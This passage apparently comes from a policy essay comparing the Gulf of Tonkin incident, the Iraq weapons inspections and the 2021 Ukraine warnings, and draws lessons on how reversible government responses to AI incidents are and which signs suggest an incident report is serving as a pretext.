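The case that the incident served as a pretext is stronger for 1964. Officials had a draft resolution by June, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been working since the spring on a list of targets in North Vietnam that eventually grew to 94. Hanyok writes that the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution gave Johnson the free hand he had wanted. George Ball, then under secretary of state, later said many of the people involved had been looking for an excuse to start bombing.

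But Johnson repeatedly passed up excuses to escalate. He ordered no strike after the real attack of 2 August or the alarm of 18 September. When guerrillas shelled an American air base at Bien Hoa on 1 November, he rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice to bomb the North. In May he had told his national security adviser that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for but saw no way out.

The historian Edwin Moïse thinks Johnson believed the report of 4 August. Fredrik Logevall argues that Johnson had real chances to avoid a large war and chose it anyway. Both can be right, because the most important choices came in 1965. The draft and the target list show that officials were ready to escalate, but not that the president had decided to.

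A correct finding within a week would have arrived on 11 August, six days after the air strikes and four days after Congress voted. It could have made a difference only if Johnson had waited for it. If he had, he probably would not have ordered the strikes, since Hanyok finds them difficult to imagine without the misread intercepts.

Congress might still have passed a resolution because of the attack on 2 August, but perhaps a narrower one. Senator Gaylord Nelson wanted to add that the United States should avoid a direct role in the fighting. Senator William Fulbright, who was managing the resolution, agreed with the sentiment but would not accept a change that might delay the vote. Without the reported second attack, Congress would have had less reason to hurry. The larger war would probably have come anyway. In February 1965 guerrillas killed eight Americans at Pleiku, in an attack that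 nobody disputes, and Johnson began sustained bombing the next month.

A fast inquiry could also have made matters worse. Hanyok describes reviews by the Pacific command, the Seventh Fleet and a Defense Department team that interviewed the crews, all of which concluded within weeks that the attack had happened. Several senior officials had doubts but kept quiet, partly because they knew that Johnson disliked uncertainty. Caverley adds that Johnson hid how much the United States was already doing in Vietnam, which an inquiry into a naval battle would not have revealed.

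### Inspectors in Iraq

Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is the hardest case for anyone who believes that verification restrains governments, because the United States and its allies invaded even though inspectors had been working in the country.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2002 | The head of British foreign intelligence reports, after talks in Washington, that people there now see military action as inevitable |
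| 26 August 2002 | Vice President Dick Cheney says that a return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever" |
| October 2002 | Congress authorizes force |
| 8 November 2002 | The UN Security Council unanimously demands that Iraq cooperate with inspections |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume |
| 14 February 2003 | Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, says his team has found no banned chemical or biological weapons, only a few empty chemical munitions |
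| 7 March 2003 | Nuclear inspectors report no sign of a revived weapons program; Blix says the remaining work needs months |
| 17 March 2003 | President Bush gives Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq |
| 20 March 2003 | The invasion begins |

Much of this fits Lebow's pattern. Officials made a demand that some of them expected Iraq to refuse. When Iraq let the inspectors in, the preparations for war continued, and Bush's final demand was that Saddam give up power. Caverley applies Lebow's category to how the administration linked Saddam to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lebow (2010), in *Why Nations Fight*, thinks security was only the justification, and that the administration mainly wanted to preserve America's dominant standing.

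The administration nevertheless had some grounds for its claims about weapons. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and many officials believed them. Gurantz accuses the administration of deception over two other claims, that Iraq was close to building a nuclear weapon and that it was working with al-Qaeda.

Blix had also not cleared Iraq. He reported that it had failed to account for old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent, and the administration insisted that Iraq prove it had destroyed them. Iraq could not easily prove this because it had destroyed much of the material in secret in 1991. The inspections were an incomplete test because the United States invaded before the inspectors could finish.

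### What the inspections changed

The inspectors did not prevent the war, but they made it harder for the United States to get help. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second Security Council resolution because they lacked the votes. France had threatened a veto, and undecided members, including Chile and Mexico, wanted to give the inspectors more time.

Other countries had mixed reasons for staying out. On 1 March Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of about 62,000 American troops, which ruled out a large invasion from the north. Most Turks opposed the war and would probably have opposed it even without Blix's reports. The financial difference is clearer. In the Gulf War of 1991, which the Security Council had authorized, other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States paid for most of the war itself.

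The political damage at home came slowly. Bush won re-election in 2004, after it was clear that Iraq had no stockpiles. Opposition to the war grew as the fighting continued, much as Caverley's view would predict.

The damage to American credibility lasted longer. Gurantz reports that when the United States warned in late 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine, some allies suspected it was exaggerating, partly because of Iraq. Officials had to show them more of the evidence, and a classified briefing at NATO headquarters on 17 November helped change their minds. The United States also kept its troops out of Ukraine, asked Ukrainian forces not to return fire unless necessary, and kept negotiating with Russia. These steps made it harder for Russia to blame someone else.

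Russia invaded anyway, but its excuses persuaded few people in Europe or the United States. Even John Mearsheimer, a prominent critic of American policy, wrote that there was "no question" Vladimir Putin had started the war. Gurantz concedes that the invasion alone might have caused this reaction, and that many countries elsewhere kept normal relations with Russia.

Verification is therefore most likely to restrain a government that needs other people's help, since a government that can act alone has much less reason to care what an inquiry finds. In October 1973 Israel learned that Egypt was about to attack and decided not to strike first. The United States had warned that it would not support Israel if Israel attacked first.

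### Which AI measures are easier to reverse

Bombing a rival's data center would raise the same problem as the 1964 air strikes. The government would need its excuse for only a few hours, and a later correction could not undo the damage. An open-ended law that let officials shut down AI models would be more like the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, because officials could keep the powers after people stopped believing in the incident that had justified them.

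Sanctions can be hard to lift even after the reason for them is gone. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union because the Soviet government was preventing Jews and others from emigrating. The restrictions formally applied to Russia until 2012, about two decades after people had become free to leave. Sanctions on a Chinese AI company might last just as long, because its American competitors would benefit from them and politicians would not want to look weak by lifting them.

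License rules and temporary suspensions are the easiest measures to reverse, as when Commerce ended its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. A finding that comes too late to prevent such a measure can still shorten it. The affected company and its customers also have a strong reason to demand evidence, whereas in wartime the public tends to rally behind its leaders. But officials may act more carelessly when they think they can reverse a decision later.

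Some non-military responses to AI incidents are hard to reverse. If a government orders a company to delete the only copies of a model, the company may have to train it again at enormous cost. A public accusation against a rival state is also hard to take back.

### Signs that a report is serving as a pretext

An official usually can't know a leader's motives, but some signs of a pretext are visible at the time. Each of these signs also has innocent explanations.

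| Sign | Example | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials drafted the measure before the event | The resolution of June 1964 | Governments plan for many events that never happen | Whether they changed the draft to fit the facts |
| The government refuses a joint inquiry | The United States in 1898 | It may be protecting secrets; South Korea refused North Korean inspectors in 2010, and most specialists accept its finding | Whether it would accept a neutral investigator |
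| Its demands have little to do with the incident | The order for Saddam to leave Iraq | The incident may be part of an older dispute, as in Cuba | What it does if the other side agrees |
| It ends the checking early | Iraq in March 2003 | It may have new evidence of an imminent attack | What has changed since it agreed to the inquiry |
| It prepares to act during the inquiry | The troops that gathered near Iraq | The threat may make the inquiry possible; Blix credited it with getting his inspectors in | Whether the preparations set a deadline for the inquiry |

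The bill on shutting down AI models shows the first sign, because it cited the Hugging Face intrusion but had been drafted before the intrusion was disclosed. But its sponsors may already have been worried about this kind of accident.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they add less if they have the same cause. For example, a government that deeply distrusts a rival will probably refuse a joint inquiry, make broad demands and have plans ready, even if it believes the report.

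It also helps to look at how the government responded to similar incidents. Johnson's restraint after Bien Hoa is good evidence that he was not simply waiting for an excuse in 1964, although the coming election gave him another reason for caution. If a government restricts one company's model over a jailbreak but ignores an equally serious jailbreak of a competitor's, it should have to explain why.

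The most useful question, asked before the inquiry begins, is what finding would persuade the government not to act. Officials who sincerely want to know the truth should be able to name one. In August 2002 Cheney in effect answered that no inspection could reassure him. When members of Congress voted in October, they could have taken his answer as a warning that the inspectors' findings might not affect the decision.
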